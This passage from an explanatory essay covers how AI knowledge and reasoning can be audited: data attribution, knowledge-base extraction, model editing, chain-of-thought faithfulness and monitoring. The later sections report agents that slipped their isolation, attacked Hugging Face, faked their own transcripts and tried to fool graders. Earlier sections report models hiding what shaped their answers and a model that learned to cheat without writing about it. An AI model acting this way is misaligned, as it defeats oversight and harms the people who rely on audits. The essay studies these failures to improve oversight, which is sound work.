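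Even a perfect estimate of how much each document affects the model could mislead. Suppose 500 documents state that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Leaving out any one of them would hardly change the model, so each would get a low score, even though the model would not know the fact if all 500 were missing. This is again the problem of support spread over many weak facts, which a ranked list of documents represents poorly.

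OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the published training data of the institute's OLMo language models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It uses an index prepared in advance, so a reader gets the matching documents in seconds. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models because the companies keep their training data private.

A match is useful, but it doesn't show that the document influenced the model's answer. If a doctor who had never seen the training data typed "ibuprofen can increase the risk of bleeding", the tool would find the same matches as if OLMo had written the sentence, although none of those documents influenced the doctor. Similarly, the model might have learned the fact from a hundred textbooks that word it differently, and would have written the same sentence if the matching leaflet had never existed. The search can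 also miss a document that did influence the model, such as a German article or a table of clinical results, because the wording is different.

The main obstacle with OLMoTrace is that it does not measure how much a document influenced the answer. Checking its matches is quick, since an auditor can get through a handful in a few minutes. Influence functions are limited first by the accuracy of their estimates, and second by the number of documents an auditor has to read. Neither method needs a model to label its results, because the documents are already in ordinary language. But if the list ran to thousands of documents, an auditor might well ask a language model to summarise it, and would then have to trust the summary.

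### Writing out what the model knows

Another possibility is to turn the model's knowledge into an explicit knowledge base and audit that instead. The largest such project is GPTKB, led by researchers in Dresden. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and prompted a model for all its knowledge of him as triples. The program then queried the other names in the answers, such as MIT, and reached Kyoto three steps from Bush.

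*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger model, and *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presented a third version in August 2026. For each version, software compared a sample of 1,000 triples with evidence from the web. It classed the triples not included in the last two columns as plausible or implausible.

| Version | Model | Triples | True | False |
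|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | 92.8% | 0.5% |

The improvement is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the software judged each triple from a few search results and rated 61% plausible but unconfirmed. The newest version also gives every entity a short description, so the judge can tell whether "Munich" means the city or the 2005 film. Hiding the descriptions lowered the share of triples rated true from 92.8% to 80%.

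*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) explains how the program makes this distinction. Each time a name comes up, a model compares it with the most similar entities already in the store, using the triple it came from as context, and decides whether the name refers to one of them or to something new. People who checked the results found that when the program treated a different name as an alias of an existing entity, it was wrong in 9 cases out of 100. The whole run took 70 days and cost $6,992.

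People also checked 200 triples from version 2.0 and judged 94.5% true and 2% false. That 2% is only four triples, so the real error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million false statements. Reading all 38.4 million triples at a minute each would take 320 person-years. Comparing them with Wikidata would not cover them all, because more than a third of the entities are not in it.

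Automated checking again relies partly on another model. The human and automated results are close for true statements, but people rated 2% of their sample false and the software only 0.5% of its own. The samples were different and the human one was small, so the gap may be partly chance. But if the software is too lenient, a larger automated sample would not reveal it, because the software would be lenient in the same way across millions of statements.

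### Does the list describe what the model uses?

Version 2.0 records where each triple came from. A reader can follow the path of questions from Vannevar Bush to any entity and see the prompt in which a model identified "The Big Apple" as New York City. This record resembles the provenance of a database, but it shows only how the program built the entry, not how the model learned the statement or whether it uses the statement when answering a doctor's question.

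One reason for doubt is that the same model can list different facts each time it is asked about a topic. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built small knowledge bases about ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index, ten times each with identical settings. Of all the entities that appeared in either of two Babylon runs, on average only 33% appeared in both, compared with 51% for the stock index. One run produced 14 triples about King Hammurabi and another produced 40.

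Much of the variation was in wording or in which topics a run reached. When Giordano and Razniewski counted names with nearly the same meaning as matches, 58% of the Babylon entities in one run had a counterpart in another. Well-known entities were more stable than obscure ones, and keeping only what several runs agreed on made the results more consistent. Runs of the same model in ten languages matched each other much less often than runs in one language, even after translation into English, so an auditor who read only the English list could miss what the model would tell a patient in Turkish.

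The lists also contain inconsistencies that a designer of an ordinary knowledge base would try to remove. GPTKB's first version had several entries for the river Elbe, three of which gave its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Of 318,000 triples recording that one person was married to another, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. A single logical rule would supply the missing triples, but a language model can output a marriage when prompted about one spouse and omit it when prompted about the other, so no single entry captures the model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues remark that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base".

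Even an accurate list of facts would not show how the model combines them. The list would probably include that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a reader might assume that the model joined the two. The attribution graph shows that Claude did so only in part, because it also used the shortcut. Editing the capital of Texas in the list would not change the model's answer.

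With this method, an auditor can search GPTKB for one subject in seconds and check the twenty or thirty triples that bear on a question, so the reader's time matters less than it first appears. It is harder to establish whether those triples contributed to the answer. Researchers can test this only by intervening in the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

A hospital could avoid the problem by using the language model only to write the triples and having a separate program reason from them. Every verdict would then have a support set that a pharmacist could check. However, the program would lack any of the model's knowledge that does not fit into triples, including how to carry out a procedure and how to interpret a doctor's question.

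## Can a fact in a neural network be corrected without unexpected side effects?

If a hospital lets the language model do the reasoning as well, it can correct a wrong fact either by changing the network's parameters or by giving the model the right fact along with each question. Retraining a large model for every error would cost far too much, so researchers have developed methods, called model editing or knowledge editing, that change individual facts directly in the parameters.

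### How ROME changes one fact

Much of the later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to study how language models store facts. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save its internal activity.
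2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activity at one point in the network. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that point carries information about the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity in a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately.

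ROME treats a matrix *W* in one of these layers as a store of key-value pairs. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying it by *W* gives a value *v*, another list of numbers, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME works out the subject's key *k*′ and searches for a value *v*′ that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces *W* with

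*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*′) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*′), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*′.

The term *v*′ − *Wk*′ is the difference between the value the model should retrieve and the one it retrieves now. The matrix *C* summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys use. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The whole change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row.

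Multiplying *W*′ by *k*′ gives exactly *v*′, as intended. But the output for every other key *k* also shifts, by a fraction *u*ᵀ*k* / *u*ᵀ*k*′ of the same change. Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that *C* treats all directions alike, and that *k*′ is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the keys of different subjects can overlap less. Still, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations of this kind between a model's internal representations.

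Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, which a model could not already have learned. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the new answer became more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, the true answer was still more likely in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. When the model was instead given ordinary further training on the new fact, that figure fell to 10.3%.

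An edit can also lead the model to make claims that nobody inserted. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark. Changing that answer takes a separate edit.

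### Thousands of edits at once

ROME starts to degrade after about 32 edits in a row. Its successor, MEMIT, calculates many edits together, as Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, describe. The change to each matrix is

*Δ* = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of *K* are the keys of all the facts to edit, and *R* holds the change each fact needs. *C*₀ represents the keys the model already uses, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the changes over several layers, six in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much.

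After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into a model, the model rated the new answer more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the question was reworded. For questions about similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the edits.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

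Suppose someone edits a model so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A person who believed this would also change some other answers and leave the rest alone:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is La Tour Eiffel? | Paris | Rome |
| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Italy |
| Which river runs through the tower's city? | Seine | Tiber |
| In which city is Gustave Eiffel's best-known work? | Paris | Rome |
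| Is the Colosseum in Rome? | Yes | Yes |
| When did builders complete the tower? | 1889 | 1889 |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| Which city held a world's fair around the tower in 1889? | Paris | Unclear |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a large test from questions like these. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The editing methods' average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy was always at least 86.8% on questions that used another name for the same subject. But GPT-2 XL edited with ROME correctly answered only 26.5% of the questions that required a logical rule, such as the one about Italy. It also kept only 37.6% of the facts about the edited subject that should not have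 changed, such as the tower's completion date.

Well-known subjects were especially difficult, probably because the model stores more facts that depend on them. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on the logical questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The consequences of a correction about warfarin might therefore be harder to update than those of a correction about an obscure drug. Cohen and colleagues tested consequences no more than two steps from the edit, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally declines as the number of steps grows.

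### Does it help to know where the fact is?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They traced each fact, tried editing it at different layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found more information.

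Edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME and MEMIT still worked on many facts that appeared to be stored outside the layers they edit.

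An auditor therefore can't take a successful edit as evidence that the old fact was stored where the edit was made. The edit may override the old fact without removing it, which would help explain why related answers often stay the same. In the Dallas example from the attribution graphs, an edit to one route might leave the other intact.

### Realistic tests

Most early tests were also too easy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests often used the same wording for the edit and the question, and fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded. They also cut off the output once it was as long as the correct answer. One edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the right answer was "April 1st", and a test that stopped after two words would have missed the nonsense that followed.

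Yang and colleagues instead edited models to correct questions they had got wrong, and let them answer normally. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The researchers then applied 1,000 edits one after another. The table gives their results for the newer Llama-3-8b:

| Method | Correct after a single edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
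|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted further training (FT-M) | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE (separate trainable memory) | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE (separate store of edits) | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

A hospital that corrected three facts a day would make 1,000 edits in less than a year. If it used ROME or MEMIT, its model would be useless by then, even though the first few corrections had seemed to work.

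### Why repeated edits cause damage

MEMIT failed here but succeeded in an earlier test with 10,000 facts, which it inserted all together. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared editing facts one after another with editing them in a single batch, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

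They explain the difference by how large the accumulated change to the weights can become. If a method ignores earlier edits, the upper limit on that change grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit grows logarithmically, and with batch editing it does not grow at all. They therefore derived a way to make edits one at a time and get the same matrix as a single batch would give. Their rule simplifies to

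*W*′ = *W* + *λ*(*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ*A*⁻¹,

where *λ* sets the importance of new facts, and *A* is a running total that represents the original keys and those of every edit so far, including the new one. If the matrix already returns the right value, *v* − *Wk* is zero and nothing changes. Rounding errors can still build up over a long series.

A method that matched batch editing would avoid much of the damage, but its edits would still be unreliable. In Yang and colleagues' more realistic test, MEMIT also did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it still scored below 30%.

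Other recent methods report progress on different tests, so their results are hard to rank:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits disrupt a few dominant directions in the weight matrices on which a model's general abilities depend. Their method, REVIVE, protects those directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits.
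- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions after a series of edits. Its method, RoSE, scored 64.9% after 40 edits on one model. On another it fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.
- *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that contain the new facts and on questions that require reasoning with them. Over five batches of edits, the model forgot earlier ones only slightly, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not fall.

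A model's score on a general exam such as MMLU is worth checking whenever its facts are edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied 1,000 edits in five combinations of model and method, using the published settings. In three of the five, the model's MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%, so checking only the corrected facts would have missed the damage.

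### What else should the model believe?

Better engineering would not determine the right answer for every row of the Eiffel Tower table. If the tower is in Rome, workers may have moved it there, or Rome may have held the fair it was built for. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that it is often undefined what a rational system should believe after an edit. For example, an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots doesn't specify whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

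Correcting a fact is difficult partly because an edit usually comes without context. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would ask who said so and whether they meant a different building. An editing method gets only the question and the new answer. The right response also depends on what the model already encodes, which nobody can read directly from it. If zoologists discover a new species and the model is updated to classify it as a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much.

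Logicians who study belief revision face the same problem, as did the editor who had to choose which of three facts about Mrs Lund to give up. The editor could see all three and choose for a medical reason. In a network, what gets given up depends on a formula that changes the weights as little as possible, and a small change in weights is not necessarily a sensible change in belief. A language model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise, because it learned to imitate many authors who disagreed with each other.

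To have a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a model on artificial sentences with known statistical links. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They could then calculate exactly how each probability should change after an edit. Even though the right answers were well defined, the edited model's probabilities consistently differed from them.

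### Keeping the facts outside the network

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and keep facts in an external store. When a question arrives, a program searches the store and adds the relevant entries to the model's prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested a minimal version, with no search, by writing "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. LLaMA's failures were also safer with this method, since it declined to answer in 71% of them, compared with 45% after a ROME edit.

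A store outside the network makes it easy to correct facts that concern one subject and change often, such as whether Mrs Lund takes warfarin. A nurse can replace the entry, record the date and source, and restore the old version if the correction was a mistake. These corrections don't change the network, so even a thousand of them won't damage it.

Even with the new fact in the prompt, a model can miss its consequences. In the set of recent facts, GPT-3 correctly answered every question like the Tiber one, but only a third of those that required a logical rule, which it often declined to answer. Today's much more capable models would probably do better, but they would still have to infer the consequences each time.

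The program also has to find the right entry. GRACE, a special kind of store, identifies an edited question by the network's internal activity. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it preserved every unrelated answer but rarely gave the corrected answer. Even with lenient scoring, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 41.2% when they put ordinary task instructions before the question. A search based on meaning should handle new wording better. But if a doctor asks why Mrs Lund bruises easily, the search might still return an old letter that lists warfarin and miss the entry recording that she stopped taking it.

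### When the store contradicts the weights

Sometimes the program finds the relevant entry but it conflicts with information in the model's weights, and neither source should always take precedence. The store is more reliable for Mrs Lund's prescriptions, but if a typing error in it lists ibuprofen as an anticoagulant, the information in the model's weights could help reveal the mistake. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that language models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when evaluating retrieved documents.

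Editing the weights can make a model worse at judging when to trust a supplied passage over its own memory. Anand measured the log-odds that a model gave to its remembered answer over the passage's answer. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of further training, one model's MMLU score was unchanged, but the spread of these log-odds across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. Suppose the model had given its own answer a probability of 95% when the passage was bad and 5% when it was good (log-odds of 3 and −3). Shrinking both log-odds by 36% changes the probabilities to about 87% and 13%, so the model distinguishes less sharply between the two cases. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A hospital that edited the weights and also supplied corrections from a store could therefore find that the edits had made the store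 less effective.

The hospital could look for conflicts by asking the model each question twice, with and without the retrieved entries, and sending a pharmacist the cases where the answers differ. Many differences would be harmless, because the model can't know what Mrs Lund takes without the entries. An auditor can also change an entry in a test copy of the store and ask the question again. If the entry now shows that she takes no anticoagulant and the model still gives warfarin as the reason ibuprofen is unsafe, the answer did not depend on that entry, even if the model cited it.

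## Can an AI system's written reasoning serve as its audit trail?

Changing an entry in a test copy of the store shows whether that entry affected an answer, but the auditor has to know which entry to try. Reading how the model reached its answer would be much easier. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For Mrs Lund, the model might write that she takes warfarin, that warfarin slows clotting, and that ibuprofen would add to her risk of bleeding. A chain of thought can serve as an audit trail only if it reflects what produced the answer and somebody has time to read it.

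### Reasons that the text leaves out

MYCIN produced its explanations by translating the rules it had run. A chain of thought is not guaranteed to reflect the model's computation, because the model generates it one token at a time, like any other text. Each token becomes input for the next, so the text can affect the answer. But the network can also compute an answer internally and produce a plausible justification for it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

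Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models leave out something that changed their answer. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Some hints presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time and R1 19%.

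If a model mentions an influence on its answer only 25% of the time, an auditor learns very little when its chain of thought doesn't mention one. Suppose there is an even chance that a patient's postcode influenced a verdict, and that the model never invents such an influence. A chain of thought that omits the postcode then lowers the probability only from 50% to about 43%. An auditor also can't treat length as a sign of completeness, because Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it.

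A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these rates may not apply to harder reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) set tasks that models could not do without writing out steps. The models could hide what they were doing only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. By this argument, a chain of thought should be more informative about a long dosing calculation than about the ibuprofen verdict, which takes two steps that a model could probably do without writing them out.

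In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The contradiction rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low figure is encouraging, but the test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers. If an unmentioned postcode pushed every verdict in the same direction, the answers would be consistent and the test would miss its influence.

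### Monitorability and how it could decline

An auditor looking for one kind of problem may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, focuses on whether a reader can detect misbehaviour from the text. It gives two reasons for hope: models need the text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and they often write down their intentions even when they don't need to.

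The position paper also calls this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift away from readable language, and future models might reason in internal numbers instead of words. Developers could also damage the text by trying to improve it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. The position paper therefore recommends that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

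In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. A hospital that had tested an earlier model's chains of thought would need to repeat the tests before relying on Astra's.

### Experts with an AI checker

Even a chain of thought that mentioned everything behind an answer could still contain false statements, and checking them takes expertise. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied how well specialists check research reports written by AI systems. Each participant had at least a PhD student's training and proposed six questions from a field in which they had published. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the participant chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

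The researchers sampled about 40 important or risky claims from each report and hid test claims with known answers among them. They made most of the test claims by introducing a realistic error into a sentence, such as by inventing a reference, reversing cause and effect, or removing a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported.

Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the test claims right. An AI checker then searched the literature and gave a verdict with reasons. When its verdict differed from the recorded one, the expert compared the two sets of reasons and decided whether to change the recorded verdict. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after a second with a better checker, and 90.9% after a third in which that checker ran on a stronger language model.

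The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for different combinations of right and wrong verdicts match the first round, and they correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Expert alone | AI checker | Claims | Expert right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts got 115 of 143 answers right, compared with the 104 they would have got right by copying the checker. They accepted most of its good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the checker had both got wrong. The procedure sends a claim back to the expert only when the checker disputes the recorded verdict, so a shared mistake can stay in the record without anyone looking at it again.

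Part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The main comparison has no group that rechecked the claims without AI, and the experts became more familiar with the reports over time. The scores also come from an unusual mix of claims. The researchers had altered 120 of the 143, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. An expert's accuracy on an ordinary report could be quite different from 60.8%.

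The work took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, checking ten million facts would take about 2,100 person-years, compared with 83 at one minute per fact. Most of the time went into the first reading. On the test set, experts reviewed 621 claims at the start but only 182 in the last round, because the checker disputed fewer verdicts. This saves work if the undisputed verdicts are right, but the checker could also fail to dispute a verdict because it makes the same mistake as the expert.

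### Finding the evidence that could change a decision

An auditor who can't check every claim could begin with those that would change the decision if they were wrong. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of a benefit that requires both residency and employment. If an applicant has a job, a mistake about residency can reverse the decision. If the applicant has no job, they don't qualify wherever they live, so the auditor can leave the residency documents until later.

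They call a piece of evidence decision-critical if some permitted change to it would change the decision while the rule and the other evidence stay the same. To train a language model to recognise such evidence, they used another model to edit cases by removing, reversing, replacing, weakening or strengthening a piece of evidence. For each edited case, they recorded whether the condition that the evidence supported had changed, and whether the decision had changed with it.

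During training, the probability that an edit changes the decision is

*s* = 1 − Σ *q*(*c*) *R*(*c*, *d*).

Here *d* is the original decision, *q*(*c*) is the probability that the condition is now in state *c* (satisfied, not satisfied or unknown), and *R*(*c*, *d*) is the probability that state *c* still leads to *d*. Suppose an edit weakens an applicant's proof of residency, so that the three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the applicant is employed, only "satisfied" still leads to approval, so *s* is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the applicant is unemployed, all three states still lead to rejection, so *s* is 0.

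In the main test, the trained model saw only the original case and one piece of evidence, and judged whether changing that evidence could change the decision. It was right 68.28% of the time, more often than any of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. Because it was wrong almost a third of the time, an auditor could use it to decide which evidence to read first, but not to rule any out.

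Examining one piece of evidence at a time can also miss evidence that the decision depends on. If two letters each prove that an applicant is resident, changing either one leaves the decision as it was, so neither is critical, even though both could be forgeries. And evidence that is critical under the rule may not be what a particular model relied on, so an auditor would have to test that separately.

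### A record too long to read

In July 2026, investigators had to audit far more text than this. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (copies of language models that use tools to carry out long tasks) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

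OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Their joint report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their main sources were the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited chains of thought.

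About 63,000 of the items on the board were ordinary messages. At a minute each, one person reading full-time could get through them in roughly six months, although many made little sense without the transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, together they would contain roughly a billion words, which would take the same person more than 30 years to read.

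### Choosing which transcripts to examine

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much this set missed, they took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author for only three of 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI found three more in a closer search, and its own larger check suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

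OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board during the period and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated their test with 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact actions that had posted them. They concluded that their data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The larger set changed their findings as well as their confidence. They learned only after receiving it that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An auditor who receives a selected record can test it the same way whenever a second record exists, because items in one should have matching entries in the other. The test would not have worked if OpenAI had kept the transcripts but lost the message board.

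### Using a model to search and summarise

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They ran it over all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model flagged relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves.

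The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to read. The investigators had no time to study most of the results from their searches for large joint projects and team structures. They also caught serious mistakes. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some of the model's work was easy to test. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the model helped estimate the times from clues such as clock readings. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The few large errors came where clues were scarce, and the largest was about nine hours.

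Judgements about motives could not be checked against known answers in this way. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in it. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

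### What the investigators could not establish

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false tool outputs that agents had created on purpose. The false outputs the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes, and their automated search had missed some false outputs that they found in other ways. OpenAI's technical report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two reports may describe different logs, but the transcripts were an outside auditor's main evidence.

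The agents had a reason to tamper because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Some even avoided looking at other agents' answers so that those answers wouldn't appear in their own records. An audit trail can therefore become less reliable when the system expects someone to check it.

Their chains of thought remained surprisingly candid. OpenAI found that the models wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the graders, and the METR and Redwood investigators found no agent reasoning about disguising its chain of thought to fool the scorer. This is good evidence that the text was useful in this incident, but weaker evidence about models in general, because a search of written reasoning may miss agents that did not write about their plans.

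Other gaps came from the limits of the assignment. The investigators could not question the internal OpenAI model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They did not learn why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. In a summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators also did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

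OpenAI examined the training question by reviewing chains of thought and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the internal model, but its report gives little detail about how it checked the results. It now plans to have AI monitors read chains of thought wherever its models are connected to tools, and to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem. The company says its current system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for.

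The usefulness of an early alert also depends on what people do with it. On 27 June, ten days before the tests that led to the attack, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

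## Is it impossible to explain an AI fully to a less complex overseer?

With more time and better records, the METR and Redwood investigators could probably have answered many of the questions they left open. But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that some questions about advanced AI would remain unanswered no matter how many people worked on them, because no human is intelligent enough to follow the full answer. If he is right, there is a limit to how much better tools and more staff can improve audits.

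### Two claims about superintelligent systems

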